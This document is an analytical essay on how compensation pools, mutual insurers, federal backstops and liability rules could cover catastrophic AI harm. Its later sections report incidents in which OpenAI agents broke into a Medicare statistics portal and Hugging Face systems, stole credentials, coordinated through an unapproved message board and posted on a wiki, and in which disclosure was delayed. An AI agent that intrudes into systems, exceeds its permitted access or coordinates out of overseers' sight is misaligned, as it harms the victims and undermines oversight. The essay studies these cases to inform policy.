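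Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. They can cover thousands of houses because few burn down in the same year. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a fault in one popular AI model could harm thousands of its business users at once, and three providers supply more than 80 per cent of deployments. The report has 37 co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market.

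The developers themselves can't buy much cover either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. A catastrophe could cost far more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses as reference points Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even a rich developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed, after a catastrophe as costly as the pandemic.

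### An early fund for unforeseeable harm

The first proposals had a more modest aim. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020; first circulated in 2019) proposed guarantee funds for victims whose lawsuits would fail for this reason or be too complicated to pursue.

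One proposal is modeled on the schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. AI companies would have to contribute in advance, with a separate fund for each sector and higher charges for riskier companies. Neither taxpayers nor AI users would pay. A victim who accepted the fund's offer would give up the right to sue, so the responsible company would pay nothing beyond its usual contributions.

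Under this arrangement, companies would lose little by admitting accidents, but they would have little reason to prevent them unless the charges reflected their precautions. The Erdélyis also thought a shock large enough to empty the funds was unlikely, so they saw little need to collect more money after an accident. Later proposals assume that such a shock is a real possibility.

### Making competitors pay the rest

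Friedman would require the other leading developers to pay any compensation that the responsible developer could not. He bases the scheme on US state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. A court would first have to hold a developer liable for a catastrophe, so victims might still have to prove negligence. Friedman accepts that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

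Each firm's share would depend on its estimated riskiness, based on figures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. If a catastrophe cost $100 billion and the responsible firm could pay $40 billion, four other firms with risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would split the remaining $60 billion, owing $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion.

If the riskiest of the four lowered its score from 4 to 3, its share would fall to $20 billion. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a catastrophe each year, that saving is worth $4 million a year, which is unlikely to persuade a large developer to use less computing power. These figures also measure a firm's size better than its care, so two firms of the same size would owe the same amount even if only one tested its models properly.

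Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is that the responsible firm would pay until it had nothing left. By Shavell's argument, the firm would therefore have as much reason to be careful as it has now.

Friedman is less sure that bankruptcy is always wise. A failing firm might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous rival. The pool could therefore start paying before the firm goes bankrupt, for example once damages exceed a fixed sum. To limit moral hazard, the firm might have to repay the money over time, as TEPCO does in Japan, and lose access to government grants.

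Friedman also points out that developers already take risks at other people's expense, since victims bear any losses a bankrupt firm can't pay for. If competitors had to cover those losses instead, they could inspect one another, agree on safety standards or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The law might have to exempt such agreements from antitrust rules.

If the fund had only a handful of members, each would have enough at stake to pay for some inspections. But the members are also rivals. The firm that would owe $24 billion faces an expected cost of $24 million a year, and it might willingly pay that to keep competitors from seeing its unreleased models.

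### A mutual insurer and a federal backstop

Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers form a mutual insurer, like NEIL in the nuclear industry. The insurer would pay members' insured losses and could fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone.

In a mutual insurer formed by AI developers, premiums would depend on each member's risk and how much AI it develops and deploys, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Without a mutual, Trout expects the largest companies to set up subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Such a subsidiary can hardly act as an independent check on its owner, and smaller developers would lack affordable cover. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurance compulsory and have insurers provide it through a joint company.

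There is little data for setting the premiums. Trout replies that nuclear insurers faced the same problem, yet by the 1970s they had estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

But reactors change slowly, whereas the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers can therefore learn little from old claims, so Trout and colleagues would have them rely more on testing the systems directly.

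Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurers would enforce good practice. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. A mutual that covered the whole industry would face less of this competition, but the companies it inspected would also choose its board.

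Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Above that, the government would have to pay. CSIS proposes a similar arrangement in which insurance pays first, then an industry pool that collects money after an accident, and then the federal government.

CSIS attributes to Trout and colleagues a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but in their text they propose neither amount for AI. The $500 million is the insurance on a nuclear site, and the "low tens of billions" is their estimate of what private markets could bear. They put the nuclear industry's pool at about $13 billion. They describe the proportions in their diagram of AI coverage as illustrative.

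Both papers also describe the federal government as the top layer of the Price-Anderson system, but for large reactors Congress has promised only to consider further relief. A guaranteed federal layer for AI would therefore be more generous than the law it is based on.

CSIS wants Congress to define in advance which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies the event. Otherwise the parties might spend years in court, as Merck and its insurers did over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. About $1.4 billion was at stake in that dispute, which they settled in January 2024.

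CSIS proposes preparing the backstop now but gathering data on losses before deciding its size. It argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance turned out to be enough. But even if the government never has to pay, developers and insurers may take larger risks because they expect it to bear the worst losses. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that federal terrorism insurance has had this effect.

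Even without a formal backstop, the government would probably help victims of a catastrophe. Having one would at least let it charge for its help and demand safety measures in return.

Price-Anderson is also the model for *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, whose examples include AI in health care and self-driving vehicles.

### Charging developers before a disaster

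Some disasters would leave nobody able to pay compensation afterwards. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for private insurance. The fee could discourage reckless training even if a disaster would bankrupt the government.

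The fee should depend on the chance of a disaster, which nobody knows. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using a method called Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. An answer scores ln(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the share of respondents who give it and *y* is the predicted share.

Suppose everyone predicts that 15 per cent of the experts will say the yearly risk of some disaster is above 1 in 1,000, and 30 per cent say so. That answer scores ln(30/15), or about 0.69, and the opposite answer scores ln(70/85), or about −0.19. Experts can usually expect their own view to be more common than others predict, so the honest answer tends to score best, provided that most other people are honest too.

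Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and surveying many more independent experts than developers. This reduces the conflict of interest, but independent experts may know much less about what happens inside the companies.

Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged for nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower them by taking other precautions. Trout's proposed AI fee could have the same fault because it would be based on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. To reward precautions, it would also have to be lower for developers with better safeguards.

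Some of the fees would pay for safety research through a matching formula. A project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several developers find useful.

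### A scheme for several countries

A national fund may not help someone harmed by a model from another country. Tran outlines a global system that would combine strict liability, a compensation pool and risk-sharing between governments. One precedent is the Paris nuclear convention and its supplement, which provide for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national cover and €300 million jointly from the member governments.

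Tran deliberately proposes no specific design, leaving open who would pay, how much, and what the responsible firm would owe. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. High insurance requirements could exclude poorer countries and small companies that adapt a foreign model and can't afford to insure against its faults. Countries with little AI industry might refuse to share the cost of accidents caused by countries with a lot of it.

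The United States and China have largely stayed out of the oil funds too, and Tran expects their rivalry to make an agreement on AI harder still.

### Which proposals would encourage reporting

| Proposal | When it pays | Who pays, and how much | What the responsible firm pays | Rules on reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi: guarantee funds | Harm was unforeseeable, or a lawsuit is impractical | AI companies in each sector, in advance, according to risk | Its usual contributions | None |
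| Friedman: shared residual liability | A liable firm can't pay | Other leading developers, afterwards, according to risk | Everything it has, or up to a lower limit | None |
| Trout and colleagues: mutual within layered cover | A member has an insured loss | Members, through premiums | Its premiums and any uninsured loss | Compulsory for severe incidents, anonymous and voluntary for others |
| CSIS: federal backstop | An official certifies a catastrophe | Insurers, then the industry, then the government; shares undecided | The first layer, through insurance | Compulsory for severe incidents, anonymous and voluntary for others |
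| Trout: government indemnity | A disaster is too large to insure | Developers, through a fee for each training run | Its fees, paid in advance | None |
| Tran: global scheme | Undecided | Companies and governments; shares undecided | Undecided | None |

Friedman's strongest protection against moral hazard, which makes a company use up its own money before the pool pays, would do nothing to encourage disclosure. In the running example, an accident causes $1,000 million of harm and $300 million in other losses, and a hidden accident has a 40 per cent chance of discovery. A company worth $2,000 million would lose $1,300 million by disclosing the accident. Its expected loss from hiding it would be at most 40 per cent of $2,000 million, or $800 million, because no penalty can take more than the company is worth, so it would hide the accident.

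Friedman's alternative is to start the pool's payments earlier. This would make disclosure cheaper for the company, so a large enough penalty could persuade it to come forward. Earlier payments would also weaken prevention somewhat.

Before an accident, the other members gain by discovering that a competitor is careless, but afterwards they may owe billions if anyone connects the competitor's model to the harm. A developer that found that evidence while inspecting a rival would then have a reason to keep quiet. A duty to report should therefore apply to the inspectors as well as to the company they inspect.

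Trout and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous database for less serious ones, with the database modelled on a US system for aviation. According to CSIS, pilots and air traffic controllers who report to that system receive some protection from enforcement, and they send in tens of thousands of reports a year. The same arrangement could work for AI with or without a compensation pool.

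Insurance can also make companies more secretive. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might become evidence of negligence. Trout considers disclosure laws and clearer liability the only real remedy. Trout and colleagues also propose encouraging insurers to require a detailed technical report before settling a major claim, and having governments adjust the rules on court evidence so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy records.

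### The case for making the developer pay more

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with 36 others, has argued for combining strict liability with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. The punitive damages would apply when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested a much larger danger.

Suppose an incident causes $10 million of damage but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $1 billion, so under Weil's approach the developer might owe $1.01 billion in total. It could probably pay this, but it could never pay $1 trillion. The approach therefore addresses the judgment-proof problem without a pool, by charging the developer for the risk while it still has money.

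However, this would have almost the opposite effect on disclosure from a pool, because it would make admitting the incident about 100 times as expensive. Engineers badly need reports of near misses, which developers can often hide.

Trout objects that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that different courts could reach very different estimates of the same remote danger. Trout also argues that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making their systems safer.

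Yet Trout has also proposed making developers strictly liable for events that "easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Compulsory insurance would pay, up to a cap, so a developer would lose less by admitting a near miss than under Weil's rule.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model law that relies on strict liability, and sets out its main terms in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). A developer would be liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or if it significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The law would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

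If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. Developers who had not contributed would owe nothing, which many people will find fairer than a pool. But the summary proposes neither a fund nor compulsory insurance, so victims of a very large disaster would receive only what the contributing developers could pay. Friedman's scheme could supply the rest, and under the model law victims would not have to prove negligence first.

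The thresholds could cause the same problem that the NRC's test caused after Three Mile Island. If an accident killed 90 people and met none of the other conditions, the victims' families might still have to prove that the developer was careless.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi oppose strict liability for all AI because they think it would discourage useful work. They would also soften the test for negligence. Under a well-known American formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. This is written as *PL > C*, where *P* is the chance of harm, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution. They would change the test to *PL > C + U*, where *U* is the benefit of AI to society.

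Under their test, a developer could skip a $5 million precaution that would prevent $10 million of expected harm if *U* was at least $5 million. This goes too far, because a safer system may be just as useful. Only benefits that the precaution would destroy should count against it.

### Selling the risk to investors

Weil has also proposed, with Daniel Reti, that developers transfer some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains, investors would place money in a separate company, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it.

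Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year. To compensate for the uncertainty, the developer would pay them an additional four to six times that amount, for a total return of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million. $500 million is only 0.4 per cent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

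The bonds could pay after a court ruling, which would be accurate but slow. They could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission. This would be faster, but the people writing the bond might choose the wrong event. They could also pay when AI losses across the industry exceed a certain total. Nobody would need to identify the company at fault, but developers would share the cost of one another's failures, which Reti and Weil warn could weaken their incentives.

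To counter this, each developer's payments would depend on an independent safety rating. Like the audited discount described earlier, this would need auditors who can tell real safeguards from good documentation.

Trout and colleagues think catastrophe bonds could help but could not replace insurers. Investors know much less about the risk than developers do, so someone would still have to inspect the companies and estimate the danger. In the cyber insurance market, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover.

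### Whether private insurance will be enough

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, American scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they reason that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialised market should develop, as it did for cyber risk.

They may well be right about everyday losses, such as a chatbot that gives customers false information. Several companies have begun to sell AI insurance without government help. But the highest limit CSIS found in this specialist market was $50 million per customer, and cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. This gives little reason to expect that private insurers will soon cover a $100 billion catastrophe.

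Lawmakers have so far shown more interest in audits and incident reports than in pooled funds. As of August 2026, none of the AI laws and bills that CSIS describes would create a compensation fund. Illinois passed a law in July requiring leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut will license private organisations to verify AI systems in a pilot starting in July 2027. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers and would include incident reporting.

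A future pool could use both the verifiers and the data. But Gabriel Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Neither rule removes the verifiers' interest in being hired again. A pool could avoid this by choosing the verifiers itself and charging all its members for them.

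## How well AI accidents fit a pooled fund

The nuclear pool can raise $15 billion because it can charge 95 reactors $158 million each. If an AI pool had six members, roughly the number of leading developers in the United States, each would owe $2.5 billion to raise the same total and $16.7 billion to cover a $100 billion loss.

### Six developers instead of 95 reactors

These are large sums even for AI companies. The $2.5 billion share is more than eight times OpenAI's reported insurance for AI risks, and the $16.7 billion share is 11 times Anthropic's copyright settlement. According to CSIS, Anthropic was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements.

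Paying in instalments would help. Spread over ten years, $16.7 billion comes to $1.67 billion a year, slightly more than the Anthropic settlement. A large technology company could probably afford that, but a younger developer that still depends on investors might not. Somebody would also have to advance the money to victims, as Japan's government did after Fukushima.

When a member can't pay, the other members' bills also rise more in a small pool than in a large one. If the payment for one reactor is missing, the bill for each of the others rises by about 1 per cent. In a pool of six AI developers, the rise is 20 per cent, and the developer that caused the catastrophe is the one most likely to be unable to pay.

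| Developers able to pay | Each owes for $15 billion | Each owes for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Six | $2.5 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Five | $3.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Four | $3.8 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Three | $5.0 billion | $33.3 billion |

Several developers could drop out of the pool together, because a catastrophe would probably hurt developers who had nothing to do with it. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation. Governments might suspend similar models, and customers might leave. Some developers also own parts of others. Google has invested billions in Anthropic, so a disaster that ruined Anthropic would cost Google money shortly before its payment to the pool came due.

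After Fukushima, Japan's electricity companies owed contributions for TEPCO's accident even from September 2013 to August 2015, when none of the country's reactors ran. They could pass the cost on to households, which had to buy electricity from someone, whereas AI companies' customers could cancel.

Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown. Insurers could worsen the slowdown by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A pool that collects its money after an accident would then have to bill its members during a recession.

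Collecting in advance avoids some of this. If six developers each paid in $250 million a year, the fund would hold $15 billion after ten years, but only $4.5 billion after three. It would need to avoid investing in technology shares, which would probably fall just when it had to sell them. An AI pool could plausibly pay for an accident costing $15 billion. For a loss of $100 billion or more, governments would have to provide most of the money, or victims would not receive it.

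### What to charge for

Dividing a bill according to tonnes of oil or number of reactors is crude, but both are easy to count and change little from year to year. Computing power is the obvious equivalent for AI, since a large data centre is hard to hide, but developers keep learning to do more with less computing power.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ computing operations and pays a levy of $100 million. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, a rival could train an equally dangerous model three years later and pay only $12.5 million. The rival's model would also fall below the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model law.

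Model size has the same weakness. Friedman would include it in his formula for dividing the bill, but he points out that a safety rule with a fixed size threshold could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may reach the same abilities at smaller sizes.

Revenue is easier to audit than computing power and is a better measure of what a company can afford. But a levy on revenue would have charged nothing for the agents in OpenAI's two best-known accidents of 2026, because OpenAI was running them internally, without customers. A levy on computing power could include such agents if it counted the power developers use to run models as well as to train them.

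The least bad choice is probably to base contributions on both kinds of computing power, at a rate that independent testers revise each year according to what a developer's models can do. Developers whose audits show good safeguards could then get a discount. Members would argue about the testers' grades, but a formula that involved no judgement would go out of date too quickly.

A levy is harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the files, so anyone can run them, and the developer can't see how people use a model or withdraw it. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models refused to process the attack data, so its staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. Z.ai had no way to measure that use,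 so it couldn't have paid a levy based on it. A large charge at release might have discouraged Z.ai from publishing a model that helped the victim of an attack.

A fund could instead copy the oil funds, which charge the companies that receive oil, not foreign shipowners. Cloud companies would pay a levy on the computing power their customers use to run large AI models, wherever the models came from. The levy would cover foreign and open-weight models, except those that people run on their own machines. But if the rate were the same for every model, the levy would give cloud companies no reason to avoid reckless developers, just as the oil levy gives refineries no reason to avoid old tankers.

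### Who decides that AI caused the harm

An oil spill is easy to see, but an epidemic or a power cut looks much the same whether or not somebody used AI to cause it. Even a victim who knows that AI caused the harm may not know whose AI it was.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. The company had analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions but still didn't know which model was behind them.

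OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the attack. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI learned from that reply that the attackers were its own agents, according to a chronology compiled from an OpenAI presentation in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

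If a fund paid only after somebody identified the model, victims would depend on this kind of luck. The fund could instead follow the oil funds' rule for mystery spills and ask claimants to prove that AI caused the harm, but not whose AI it was. Hugging Face could probably have met that test with its log. The victims of an engineered virus would have no log, and the evidence might be on a laptop that nobody ever found.

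The rule would also need a limit. It is usually clear whether an oil spill involved a tanker, but AI can play a minor role in a crime, and many criminals now use it for some part of their work. If any use of AI were enough for a claim, developers would be paying for general insurance against cybercrime. Claimants should have to show that AI made the harm possible or much worse, although this is considerably harder to prove than AI's involvement.

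Someone would have to judge that evidence. Friedman suggests the trigger could be a court judgment above a fixed sum or a decision by an administrative authority. An authority could move faster than a court, but it would depend on records that only the developer holds.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of the difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, carried it out with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unapproved message board. OpenAI had defined the period that counted as the incident.

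Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to the full report that beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI redacted some of the report, though the investigators said they had pointed out every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They were able to learn a lot about the agents' behaviour, but an investigation like this would be a weak basis for paying out billions of dollars, especially if the developer disputed the findings.

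The law would need to require developers to keep the records and give an official certifier the right to see them. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Even with good records, a decision could take months, so the fund could cover victims' emergency costs as soon as the certifier thought AI was the likely cause, and settle the larger claims later.

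### The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

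OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

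| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 19 June | Within 7–13 July, the period OpenAI defined |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | By 12 August | 20 July |
| How the victim learned of the breach | OpenAI's email of 10 September | Its own monitoring, before 16 July |
| OpenAI's delay in telling the victim after it knew | At least 29 days | None, since they worked it out together |
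| Known harm | The agent read program files and non-public data; OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records | The agents reached internal datasets and credentials; Hugging Face had to rebuild some systems |

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, attributed the Medicare delay to the company wanting to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to give a warning with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

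Nobody has published a figure for the losses in either case. The closest is Hugging Face's demand that OpenAI give it $100 million worth of computing power, which may be well above or below what the attack cost. Hugging Face also asked for the complete records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

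Much of what OpenAI faced had little to do with compensation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company apologised to Australia in September and promised money for the country's cyber defences. The Australian government was considering whether the breach had broken the law. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that a public interest law group sued in the United States over the Hugging Face attack. The group asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit meritless.

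### What a fund would have changed

Only OpenAI knows how it weighed these costs, but a fund would probably have had little effect. A pool like the one for US reactors, which covers only damage beyond a first layer of $500 million, would have paid nothing in either case.

Even a pool that paid from the first dollar would have made little difference to the cost of disclosure. Suppose OpenAI expected to lose $500 million through damaged trust, penalties and new restrictions, and to owe Hugging Face the full $100 million. If a pool paid 90 per cent of the compensation, disclosure would have cost OpenAI $510 million instead of $600 million, a fall of 15 per cent. If compensation for the Medicare breach had been $10 million, the fall would have been less than 2 per cent.

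The chance of discovery fits the dates better. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI learned of its own role. The National (2026) was discussing OpenAI's statement on 23 July, so OpenAI had gone public within about three days. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell it. Two cases can't prove this was the reason, and Kwon's explanation may be entirely true. A company has more time to check its facts when nobody else knows about the accident.

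Compensation can hardly have mattered in another incident, in which OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already made public. The wiki's owner was unlikely to claim a sum that would worry OpenAI, so a pool could not have made the incident much easier to admit.

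The Medicare email is harder to explain by the chance of discovery alone, because the incident might have stayed secret if OpenAI had said nothing. OpenAI may have thought it owed the agency a warning. It may also have feared another leak, as it sent the email three days after Nolan's article, though the timing could be a coincidence. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Even if it owed each of them $1 million, the total would be about $100 million, a third of its reported insurance, so it could pay without help from its competitors.

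A reporting deadline would have addressed the delay more directly. The law Illinois passed in July gives leading developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Services Australia. The deadline for Hugging Face would have been 23 July, and OpenAI had spoken publicly by then.

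The Illinois law might not have helped. The breach came before the law passed, and an intrusion with no known injuries or major damage may not count as critical under it. A report to Illinois officials would have helped Australia only if they had passed it on. Australia is considering its own reporting duty, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. The duty should come with an address for reports that someone monitors around the clock.

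A deadline can't help until the developer notices the accident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice this one. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for others. A less willing company may prefer not to look, so a pool could require every member to search and split the cost among them. At OpenAI's rate, a year of searching by one company would cost about $180 million, or $30 million for each of six members.

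A pool could also make early reporting a condition of cover. Many liability policies let a customer notify the insurer of an event that might lead to a claim, and the policy covers the claim even if it arrives years later. Under a similar rule, a developer that reported a breach like the Medicare one within 72 hours would keep its full cover if serious harm came to light afterwards. One that didn't report it would have to repay the pool for some of that harm. This would give developers a reason to report accidents that seem harmless, but only if they thought such an accident might lead to a very large claim.
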